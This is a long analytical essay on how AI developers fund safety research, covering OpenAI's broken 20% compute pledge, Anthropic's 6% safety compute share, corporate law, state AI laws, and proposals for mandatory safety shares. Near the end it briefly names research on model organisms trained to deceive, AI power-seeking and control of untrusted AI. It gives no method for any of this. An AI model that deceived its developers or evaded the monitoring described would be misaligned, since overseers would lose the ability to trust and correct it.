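OpenAI disputes that it broke its promise. Later in 2024 it wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company over several years, and that it was still keeping it. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence. The claim is also hard to disprove, because it depends on what OpenAI counts as safety work. Any proposal for companies to spend a fixed share of their budget on safety would face the same problem.

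The Superalignment team depended on Sutskever for protection, a weakness that had little to do with money. He was one of OpenAI's most senior people when he helped start the team. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. Sutskever had sided against Altman and largely disappeared from view afterwards, so the team lost his protection about six months before it was disbanded.

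### Safety work at OpenAI since then

By August 2024, at least eight more people had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, another co-founder, according to Fortune (2024). Miles Brundage, who advised on OpenAI's readiness for very capable systems, also left, and the company dissolved his team. In February 2026, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a six-person group it had started 16 months earlier, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* on Intelligibberish, a small website whose account of the closure deserves some caution.

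Despite these closures, OpenAI may be doing as much safety research as it did in 2023, or more. Staff from the closed teams may have moved to other groups, and the company has grown so quickly that it may have hired many more people to test its products. No public count of its safety staff or spending in 2026 has been found. As at Meta, though, the closures make any one programme hard to follow from outside.

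OpenAI had no profitable sister business and lost a lot of money in these years, but it kept raising money and buying computing capacity. It gave most of that capacity to work other than Superalignment, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for what happened to the team.

### Anthropic's engineers and its 6%

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in August 2026 that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Those engineers would otherwise have been building things to sell. The move only partly helped safety research. Security work can keep thieves away from a dangerous model, but reliability work mostly keeps the service running, which customers already pay for. The transfer is good evidence that Anthropic will slow product work for some purposes, but weak evidence about how it treats researchers whose work no customer needs.

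Anthropic published a better guide the next month, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic measured how it divided its computing capacity from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% for research and development driven by AI systems.

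Neither share counts the computing used to answer customers' questions, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would be smaller. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company considers both estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Both figures cover a single week and use Anthropic's own definition of safety work.

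The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If, hypothetically, half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $270 million in six months, far more than the salaries of a team the size of Google DeepMind's.

Six per cent can be more compute than the 20% that OpenAI promised, because the 6% is a share of current research compute and the 20% was a share of a total fixed three years earlier. In the invented example above, a quarter of the promised 20 units would be only 0.4% of what OpenAI used in the fourth year.

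Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. An earlier draft did not state how much the company spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic wrote in that draft that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. It also told investors that it needed a steady run of new models to stay competitive. DeepMind's safety team describes the same pressures inside Google.

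The public version disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can cost far more than a research budget, so it is stronger evidence of commitment than the 150 engineers. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised Google's testing report for Gemini 3 Pro, concluded that the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that it would not slow development on its own.

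### Investors in place of a parent

Anthropic is only partly on its own. In the first half of 2026 it had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, while SpaceX's AI segment lost about $3.8 billion. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that reflected its rising valuation. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its investors, including Alphabet, had therefore given it the kind of financial cushion that Alphabet gives DeepMind.

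Anthropic holds its money in its own accounts, whereas DeepMind has to rely on Google's yearly assurance of funding. Anthropic's shareholders can't take back what they have invested, but they can refuse to invest more, and Anthropic has promised so much to computing suppliers that it may well need to ask for more.

### How much four companies can prove

Google DeepMind and xAI each have a profitable sister business, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. DeepMind's safety team has grown and reports no shortage of computing power, but xAI seems to have lost most of its safety team. OpenAI broke up the safety team it had promised computing power, while Anthropic reports that a modest but measurable share of its computing goes to safety. On this evidence, having a rich parent company does not predict how a developer treats its safety researchers.

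Four companies are too few to rule out an effect of funding, because they differ in many other ways. Musk was sceptical of safety departments and had the votes to act on his view. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and DeepMind's founders cared about safety before Google bought them. The beliefs of whoever controls each company could explain all four outcomes, and could also hide a smaller effect of funding.

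xAI might have provided a cleaner comparison, since it changed from a separate company into part of a larger one. But the merger, the reorganisation and the departures all came within weeks of one another, and no figures for its safety staff or budget before and after have turned up.

The evidence also comes from different kinds of sources. Most of what is known about xAI and about OpenAI's computing comes from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and satisfied employees rarely talk to reporters. Anthropic's figures come from the company itself, which was preparing to sell shares and had a reputation for safety to protect.

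All four cases also date from a boom in which investors gave AI companies almost any sum they asked for. The studies of diversified companies found that internal funding is most valuable when outside money is scarce. Starlink's profit may matter little to xAI's researchers while SpaceX can offer $75 billion of shares, but it may matter a great deal if lenders and shareholders stop paying for data centres. Anthropic would then have to rely on its sales and reserves, and its managers would have to decide whether 6% was too much.

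Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish their own compute figures. Business Today noted that there is no standard method yet, so companies could still choose definitions that make them look good. But quarterly figures from all four companies would reveal cuts to safety research long before resignation letters did.

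## What directors may spend, and what laws and pledges ask of them

At the four AI developers compared above, the beliefs of whoever controlled the company seemed to matter more to safety researchers than the company's wealth. American company law gives the people in control almost complete freedom to spend shareholders' money on safety, and only slightly less freedom to withhold it. Newer laws on advanced AI require companies to publish documents, report serious incidents and, in one state, hire an auditor. None sets a minimum amount of money, staff or compute for safety research.

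### Why a safety budget is hard to challenge in court

Alphabet, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. A shareholder who thinks its directors are wasting money on safety research can sue them there, but would have to overcome the business judgment rule, under which the court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, the judge will not consider whether the decision was wise. If the presumption stands, the shareholder has to prove waste, which means spending so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could think the company got fair value.

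Directors therefore don't have to prove that a safety team saves more than it costs. They need an honest and plausible belief that it helps the company, such as by preventing accidents or reassuring customers. Because nobody can measure precisely how much the team reduces risk, its spending is harder to defend in a budget meeting but also harder for a shareholder to challenge in court.

Directors risk losing in court mainly when they say they are not trying to benefit shareholders. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, although Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million. He wanted to cut the price of his cars and employ more men, and he said the company had made too much money. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit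 of its stockholders, and it ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let the company build a new plant that the Dodges had tried to stop, because judges "are not business experts".

A Delaware court reached a similar result in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist charged for very few of the classified advertisements on its website. Its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to preserve this public-service culture after their deaths. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the stake of anyone who bought too many shares, including eBay, which owned about 28%. Chancellor William Chandler cancelled the plan. He held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that they admitted was not meant to increase the company's value for stockholders. He did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements.

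A chief executive who said that a safety team existed only to protect strangers, at shareholders' expense, would be taking a similar risk. In the earlier notation, such a team's benefit to the company, *b*, is less than its cost, *c*. The risk is small in practice, since an executive can nearly always point to some benefit to the company. Delaware law also allows companies to make reasonable donations for charitable, scientific or educational purposes, which would probably cover grants to university safety researchers.

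Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The directors can therefore openly count the benefit to outsiders, *e*, when they set a safety budget. But outsiders can't sue to demand a larger one, because Delaware gives that right only to shareholders with a minimum stake.

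### The duty to watch for serious risks

Shareholders can also sue directors for giving too little attention to a danger. Caremark, a healthcare company, had to pay about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit in 1996, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. He also wrote that such a suit is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. Directors breach the duty if they never set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

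In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder got past the first stage of such a case. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its managers had received positive tests for listeria for years, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with government rules and inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream, and the directors had made no effort to monitor it themselves. The parties later settled for $60 million.

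A board that never received a report on the dangers of its company's AI models could be in a similar position. The duty would then require the company to pay for testing its models and for a way to report bad results to the directors, but it probably would not require much more. The business judgment rule would again protect directors who read the reports and decided that a small team was enough, unless they acted in bad faith.

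Courts have also applied the duty mainly where a company broke the law. In 2020 hackers got into the software company SolarWinds and, through it, its customers. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors allowed the company to break any law. AI developers were in a similar position when no American law dealt with severe AI risks. Some states now require them to publish and follow safety rules, so a board that ignores a breach of those rules may also be ignoring a breach of the law. No court is known to have ruled on this yet.

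### Founders who control the votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, because their shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk has an even larger majority at SpaceX. These founders can choose the directors, so other shareholders can't replace a board that they think spends too much or too little on safety. This protects a safety team that the founder values, but it also means shareholders can't save one that the founder thinks is pointless.

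Shareholders can still put proposals to a vote, but these are usually advisory. If Zuckerberg opposed a proposal at Meta and three-quarters of the other votes supported it, the official result would be 30% in favor. No known proposal asks any of these companies for a minimum safety budget, staff or compute. The closest ones ask for reports. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on AI-generated misinformation. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so most of its investors evidently did not want the report.

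### What the laws and the accord require

| Rule | What companies have to do | When it starts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Assess and limit severe risks, and give the responsible staff suitable resources | EU duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Attorney general |
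| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, hire an independent auditor every year | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit | Attorney general |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | First steps due by 31 December 2026 | Nobody |

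The EU code comes closest to regulating a safety budget. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". A company that signs it must make sure that the people who manage severe risks have appropriate staff, money, information and compute. The code sets no amount or share, so each company makes the first judgment about what is appropriate.

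The Commission can disagree, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's in 2025, the maximum would be $12 billion. The Commission would find it easier to show that a company skipped a test than that its safety team needed 20 more people. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

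The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency and is much narrower than a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York then amended its law to match California's more closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the main obligations in both states apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The amendment also cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

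These fines are small next to the cost of research. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, New York's highest fine would pay for three researchers for one year, so a company that cared only about avoiding a single fine would not hire a large team to do it.

The published frameworks may help safety staff more than the fines do. A company that has announced which tests it will run must either have people to run them or admit that it did not run them. The demand is much like the one Google's own Frontier Safety Framework creates, except that a state can now enforce it. It helps the staff who test models before release but does little for researchers studying how to supervise future systems, because few companies would promise results from that work.

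Illinois is the only one of the three states that makes companies buy something. Developers above the same revenue threshold must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). This requirement and the duty to publish a framework both start in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies will also need staff who can answer the auditor's questions. An audit can show that a company is not following its framework, but the company writes the framework and may respond by promising less.

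Congress may change these state requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have stopped states from adding obligations for AI developers on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed a version in November 2026 that would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

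The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026, is one page long and voluntary. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft is not on the list. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

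Each company that signed the accord promises to give an internal team the power to check that its controls work and that problems get fixed. Musk signed for xAI seven months after he dismissed separate safety departments as powerless. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form this team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. xAI could meet these terms by having a few engineers monitor its models, without anyone doing research.

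The board committee may matter even though the accord lacks enforcement. It will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, so directors will find it harder to say later that nobody warned them. In Delaware, a shareholder could use those reports to argue that the board knowingly ignored a danger. This gives managers a reason to fund the work that directors ask about, but it may also make them careful about what they put in writing, as Meta's lawyers were with research on teenagers.

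### A fixed share for safety

None of these rules contains a number, so some researchers have proposed one. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which Science published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They chose a third so that the money would be comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. Anca Dragan, a co-author, joined Google DeepMind after they wrote the paper and now oversees the safety team there. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, not of the whole budget, but it suggests that even a company known for safety may be far from that target.

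A fixed share would suit a team with no revenue because, as with the fee that telephone companies paid for Bell Labs, the money would grow with the business and the team would not have to justify its budget every year. Someone would have to define the total it is taken from, though, as the dispute over OpenAI's 20% promise showed. Listed companies' segment reports would not help, because they do not separate safety research from other research.

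Deciding what counts as safety is harder still. Bengio and colleagues' list of safety research includes training models not to give false but convincing answers, because people can't supervise a system that misleads them. Customers also pay for accurate answers, so a company would do much of this work anyway. Suppose (with invented figures) that a company spends 900 on AI research, labels 50 of it as safety, and needs 300 to reach a third. If it already spends 150 on making answers more accurate and 100 on making its products harder to hack, it can meet the target by relabeling both, without doing any new research.

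The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American government make companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety and publish the code and results. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, and would not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. Companies would have little reason to use this compute to improve their products, because they would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor.

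The publication rule has drawbacks, which the AI Futures Project partly accepts. A company might keep its best models and code out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. Some safeguards would also have to stay secret, as they do at Google DeepMind. The project would let auditors approve exceptions. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on product research, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rule seemed to work. The rule is a sensible answer to relabelling, but it would make the funded research less like the work safety teams do inside companies now.

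### Who gives up the chips

A minimum share also takes compute away from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from paying customers with taking it from research on more capable models. In his model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. It is in an 18-month period in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, and its compute doubles every six months. Capability advances at the pace

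*φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

where *F* is the current level of capability, *x* is the share of compute in capability research, *K* is total compute and *φ* is how productive a model of that level is at research. Gan sets *ε* at one-half, so progress falls by less than the compute does. Cutting *x* from 50% to 40.7%, for example, slows progress by about 10% at a given date and level of capability.

Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the results compare the choices but do not estimate the real danger. If customers give up the compute, safety's share can rise to 14.8% and the risk falls to 57.7%, with no delay to new models. Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it delays both the better models customers are waiting for and the compute that will be free to serve them when development ends.

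Which source of safety compute involves the smaller loss depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. If they could use all of it at once, delay would cause large losses, and the safety compute should come from customer services. If they could use none of it, the best constant split takes all the extra safety compute from capability research and lowers the risk to 54.8%, with the same loss of services. Gan adds that one leading developer's accounts for 2026 put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. In the model, taking compute from capability research always involves the smaller loss once that research's share passes 64%. Given those accounts, a minimum safety share should come out of the compute for new models, even though executives in a commercial race are likely to defend that use most strongly.

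In the model, a falling share of compute for safety also works better than a constant one. When customers pay, a rule that starts the share above a third and lowers it to 5% by the halfway point in capability cuts the risk to about 51%. A constant 14.8% costs customers the same and leaves the risk at 57.7%. Early safety research does more good because it reduces every danger that comes later. The AI Futures Project instead plans to raise the share from 5% to 25%, to allow time to find out whether the rule can be enforced. The two plans could be compatible if a government tested the rule before AI systems began to speed up research.

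Gan's calculations mostly assume that everyone can tell safety research from capability research. He finds that when safety work also advances capability, a company or regulator loses more by committing to a fixed share before it knows how the research will turn out.

### Grades from outside

Without a common definition or published budgets, outside groups grade companies on what they can see. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that wants stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades each developer. In July 2025 Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, while Meta and xAI each got a D. The order broadly matches what is known about their safety teams, though xAI's grade came before most of the departures described above.

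The panel considers, among other things, the safety research that companies publish and the help they give to outside researchers. Neither directly measures money, staff or compute. A company could spend more on safety and still get a lower grade if it stopped publishing the results, as Google DeepMind has done with some of its work.

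## What changes when the company is the only possible customer

Outside groups can grade an AI company's safety work, but the company is its only possible customer. Some of the same companies' other units could sell their work to outside customers or shares to outside investors. Two clear examples are Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, and its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

### Two Alphabet units with outside investors

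In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Alphabet remained the majority investor. Most of the money probably came from Alphabet. Before the round closed, Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet would provide about $13 billion. Waymo later confirmed that its parent had taken part but did not give the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). If Fortune's figure was right, outsiders paid about $3 billion for roughly 2.4% of the company.

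Even that small purchase gave Alphabet a price for the whole business, set partly by people who would lose money if they were wrong. Later share sales can update that price. Waymo has since held early talks about a sale of employees' shares that would value it at about $140 billion, according to Reuters' *Waymo serait en pourparlers pour une cession d'actions à ses salariés*.

Outside investors also supply money that the parent would otherwise have to provide. Waymo took out its first loan in October 2026, borrowing $5 billion from a group led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). The interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (Dina, 2026). That margin alone would cost Waymo about $260 million a year. Alphabet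 could probably borrow at a much lower rate, so the lenders seem to have judged Waymo's risk separately from its parent's. Between the loan and the share sale, outsiders provided perhaps $8 billion of the $21 billion that Waymo raised in 2026.

The price gives Alphabet a reason to keep Waymo alive through a bad year. If "majority investor" means that Alphabet owns more than half of the shares, its stake was worth over $63 billion in February. A chief executive who lost faith in driverless taxis would try to sell that stake before closing the company. (Alphabet might not get $63 billion for it, because the price comes from a few investors buying a small part.)

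Isomorphic Labs is a closer comparison with a safety team because it came out of Google DeepMind. Alphabet formed it in 2021 to commercialize AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion. Thrive Capital led the round, joined by investors from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and the British government, as well as Alphabet and two of its investment funds, GV and CapitalG. *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to 'solve all disease'* (Buntz, 2026) put the company's total outside capital at about $2.6 billion, which seems to include some of Alphabet's money.

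Isomorphic Labs, led by Demis Hassabis, began designing drugs with methods DeepMind had developed as research. Isomorphic can raise billions because a successful drug has buyers, while research that lowers the chance of an AI accident yields no product to sell.

### A budget without a price

Alphabet has no offers from outside customers to show what its safety researchers' work is worth. The fee it pays DeepMind does not help, because Alphabet sets that fee itself. A finance chief therefore needs another way to decide how much to budget for a safety team next year.

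The easiest guide to how much to spend is last year's budget, and the study by Shin and Stulz suggests that small divisions often get their usual share whatever their prospects. Another guide is what rivals spend. Suppose four AI developers each set safety's share of their compute at the average of the other three. If they all start at 5%, they will stay there, and the same is true of 30%. Each can defend its figure by pointing to the others, but none has learned which figure is right. If one of them then cuts its share from 5% to 2%, the average that each of the others uses falls to 4%, which gives them an excuse to cut too.

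When the company is the only possible customer, funding for safety research depends on the convictions of the people in charge. Those convictions can produce a generous budget, as they may have done at DeepMind before Google bought it, or almost none, as at xAI. They can also determine which topics get money. There is no equivalent of Waymo's lenders, who would charge more if they thought the managers were wrong.

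### What the researchers can bargain with

A unit's bargaining position depends on its outside option, which is what it could do if the parent stopped paying. Suppose a unit costs 40 a year to run and its parent thinks the work is worth 60. With no other buyer, the parent can offer 40 and the unit has to accept. If another company would pay 50 for the same work, the parent has to offer at least 50, which leaves the unit at least 10 to spend as it likes.

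An outside buyer matters more when the parent loses interest. If the parent's estimate of a unit's value falls from 60 to 30, it will sell the unit to a company that values it at 50, but close it if nobody else wants it. Bellcore's owners, for example, sold it to SAIC. A safety team that studies its parent's unreleased models has almost nothing to sell without the parent's permission.

Rivals still want the team's researchers, who can leave, but a rival's offer goes to a person and does not protect the project. Suppose the team's budget of 40 pays 20 researchers 1 each and leaves 20 for computing. If a rival offers each researcher 1.3, the company can match it by raising the wage bill to 26. Unless it also raises the budget, only 14 is left for computing, so the researchers earn more but have less computing for their work. A chief executive might instead offer more computing, as Scharfstein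 and Stein's argument about rewards in kind suggests, so the outcome depends on what the researchers ask for and whether they ask together.

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic shows the difference between a researcher's outside option and a team's. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Leike said he would continue working on AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The team had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do inside GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The study describes it as unclear whether OpenAI would continue that kind of work. Leike could take his ideas and reputation with him, but OpenAI kept the computing budget and the unreleased models.

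Researchers who leave a company also lose access to its data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists data that only the companies hold, including records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models and the results of internal tests. A researcher studying how a chatbot affects its users needs the conversation records and incident reports. At a university, that researcher would have to work from public incidents and the few conversation logs that have become available.

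The company also normally owns what its researchers find and decides whether they may publish it. This weakens their position, because a researcher whose best work is secret has less to show the next employer, and a charity cannot easily judge whether that work deserves a grant. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed.

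A group can leave together if it finds investors, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. But those investors bought shares in a company that would build and sell AI models, so Anthropic could pay for safety research only by also entering the business it was worried about.

### The advantages of having no outside customer

Independence constrains Waymo and Isomorphic because their investors expect a return. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it would use the new money to expand its business and advance its drug candidates. A scientist there would probably have to drop an interesting question about proteins if it could not lead to a drug. A safety team inside Alphabet can spend a year on a question with no commercial use if its managers allow it.

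The team can also drop a method without alarming its funders, as DeepMind's interpretability researchers did when they largely abandoned sparse autoencoders. A start-up that had raised money to develop that method would have found it much harder to announce the change.

Outside customers can make safety work less honest, especially when the customer has to pass the test it is buying. An in-house tester doesn't have to win next year's contract, but Delaney and colleagues warn that a firm paid by AI companies to design safety tests may make the tests too easy, since developers may prefer to hire whoever sets the easiest one. They compare this with accountants who audited their clients too leniently.

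An in-house tester has only one customer, its employer. This works better than commercial testing when the employer wants to hear bad news. Otherwise, a testing firm with fifty clients is in a stronger position because it can risk annoying one of them.

### Who could pay the missing 15

Suppose a safety project costs 40 and is worth 30 to the company and 200 to everyone else. The project has a net benefit of 190, but a company that counts only its own benefit would stop it to avoid losing 10. If outside buyers paid 15 for the results, the company would gain 5 and continue the project, and outsiders would still be 185 better off.

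Any payment above 10 is enough, and outsiders could pay up to 200 without ending up worse off. But the money is hard to collect. If the benefit of 200 is spread over 10 million people, each gains 0.00002 whether or not they pay.

The company could restrict the results to paying buyers, but the results would then be worth much less in total. Suppose the buyers pay 15 for a tool that is worth 25 to them, and nobody else can use it. The company gains 5 and the buyers gain 10, for a total of 15 instead of 190. That is better than stopping the project, but a grant of 15 on condition that the company publishes the results would preserve the full 190.

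Some safety work does have outside buyers. Businesses that use AI models buy software to stop attackers from manipulating a chatbot, to keep confidential data out of its answers and to test it for weaknesses. Larger security and networking companies have been buying the start-ups that make these tools. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. A bank will pay for such a tool because the bank suffers if its chatbot leaks customers' details. It has much less reason to pay for research into whether a future system might deceive its developers, since it would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

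Governments can pay for work that benefits everyone. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that supports attempts to build systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below a set limit. Companies have little reason to fund this approach because it would take years and may produce weaker systems. The British government has also invested in Isomorphic, where it can hope to make money on its shares. A safety team has no shares to offer, so a government has to treat its contribution as spent.

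Charities can do the same, but they risk paying a rich company for work it would have done anyway. If the project is really worth 45 to the company, the company can claim that it is worth only 30 and collect the 15. The charity cannot check, because nobody can measure the benefit precisely. It may do better to fund work that companies are unlikely to do at all, at a university or an independent laboratory.

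A joint industry fund could collect from rivals, who also gain when another developer avoids an accident. Suppose five rivals each gain 6 of the 200. If each paid 3, they would raise the 15 and each be 3 better off. But a rival that refused to pay would still gain 6 if the other four covered its share, so the companies would have to commit themselves before the project began. Several leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a body for cooperation on safety. In 2023 it announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, partly from charities, a tiny amount compared with what its members spend on AI. Delaney and colleagues also mention obstacles to joint safety work, including competition law, the cost of coordinating researchers at different companies and reluctance to share trade secrets. A fund that gave grants to outside researchers would avoid some of these.

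### What companies choose to publish

A charity that wants to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway needs to know what those companies already do. Delaney and colleagues tried to find out by sorting 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into one category based on its title and abstract.

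They then asked whether each category could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training models on people's judgments of their answers does well on all three. Researchers first developed it partly for safety, but it also makes a chatbot far more helpful, so customers pay for it without thinking of it as safety. It belongs to the largest category, which has 39% of the papers.

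The table gives the number of papers in each category. The last column is a judgment based on these incentives and the cases above and does not come from the study.

| Kind of research | Papers | Who outside the company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Customers, for a more helpful model |
| Interpretability | 19 | Few so far, mainly for monitoring tools |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 | Buyers of security tools |
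| Safety tests | 9 | Developers and governments |
| Honest AI | 3 | Customers, for more reliable answers |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Almost nobody except charities and governments |
| Safety by design | 2 | Governments |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | A few, mainly to comply with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Almost nobody except charities and governments |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Almost nobody except charities and governments |
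| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Perhaps companies that run AI agents |

Even categories of safety research that have a market include some work without buyers. Customers pay for today's human-feedback training, but debate between AI systems, which the study puts in the same category, is not ready for use in products. Robustness research that stops attacks on current chatbots has buyers, but research on how a much more capable system might fail probably does not.

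Interpretability is harder to explain by incentives. It was the second-largest category, although customers rarely notice it. Delaney and his co-authors thought it might attract skilled researchers and help companies understand how to build better models. But Anthropic wrote most of these papers, and they suggest the company's values and history may be the reason. If so, much of the published interpretability research depended on the convictions of one company's leaders.

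The study predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, safety among several AI systems, and safety by design. Model organisms are small models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study deception or similar faults in a simpler system. A company gets little credit for building a deceptive model, and the results could be used against it in court, as Meta's research on teenagers was. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company has a strong reason to prevent the harm. Safety by design competes with methods that already work well enough to sell.

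Delaney and his co-authors expected control research to grow if people outside the companies showed it was promising. As of July 2024, they had found no papers on it from the three companies. Two years later, Google DeepMind had published its AI Control Roadmap and was monitoring some of its own agents. This fits their forecast, but one company's decision is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

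The study may miss useful research that companies keep secret, which the authors warned was especially likely for robustness, where a paper could help attackers. Its search also left out some DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems. The authors did not analyze the beliefs of companies' leaders, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew.

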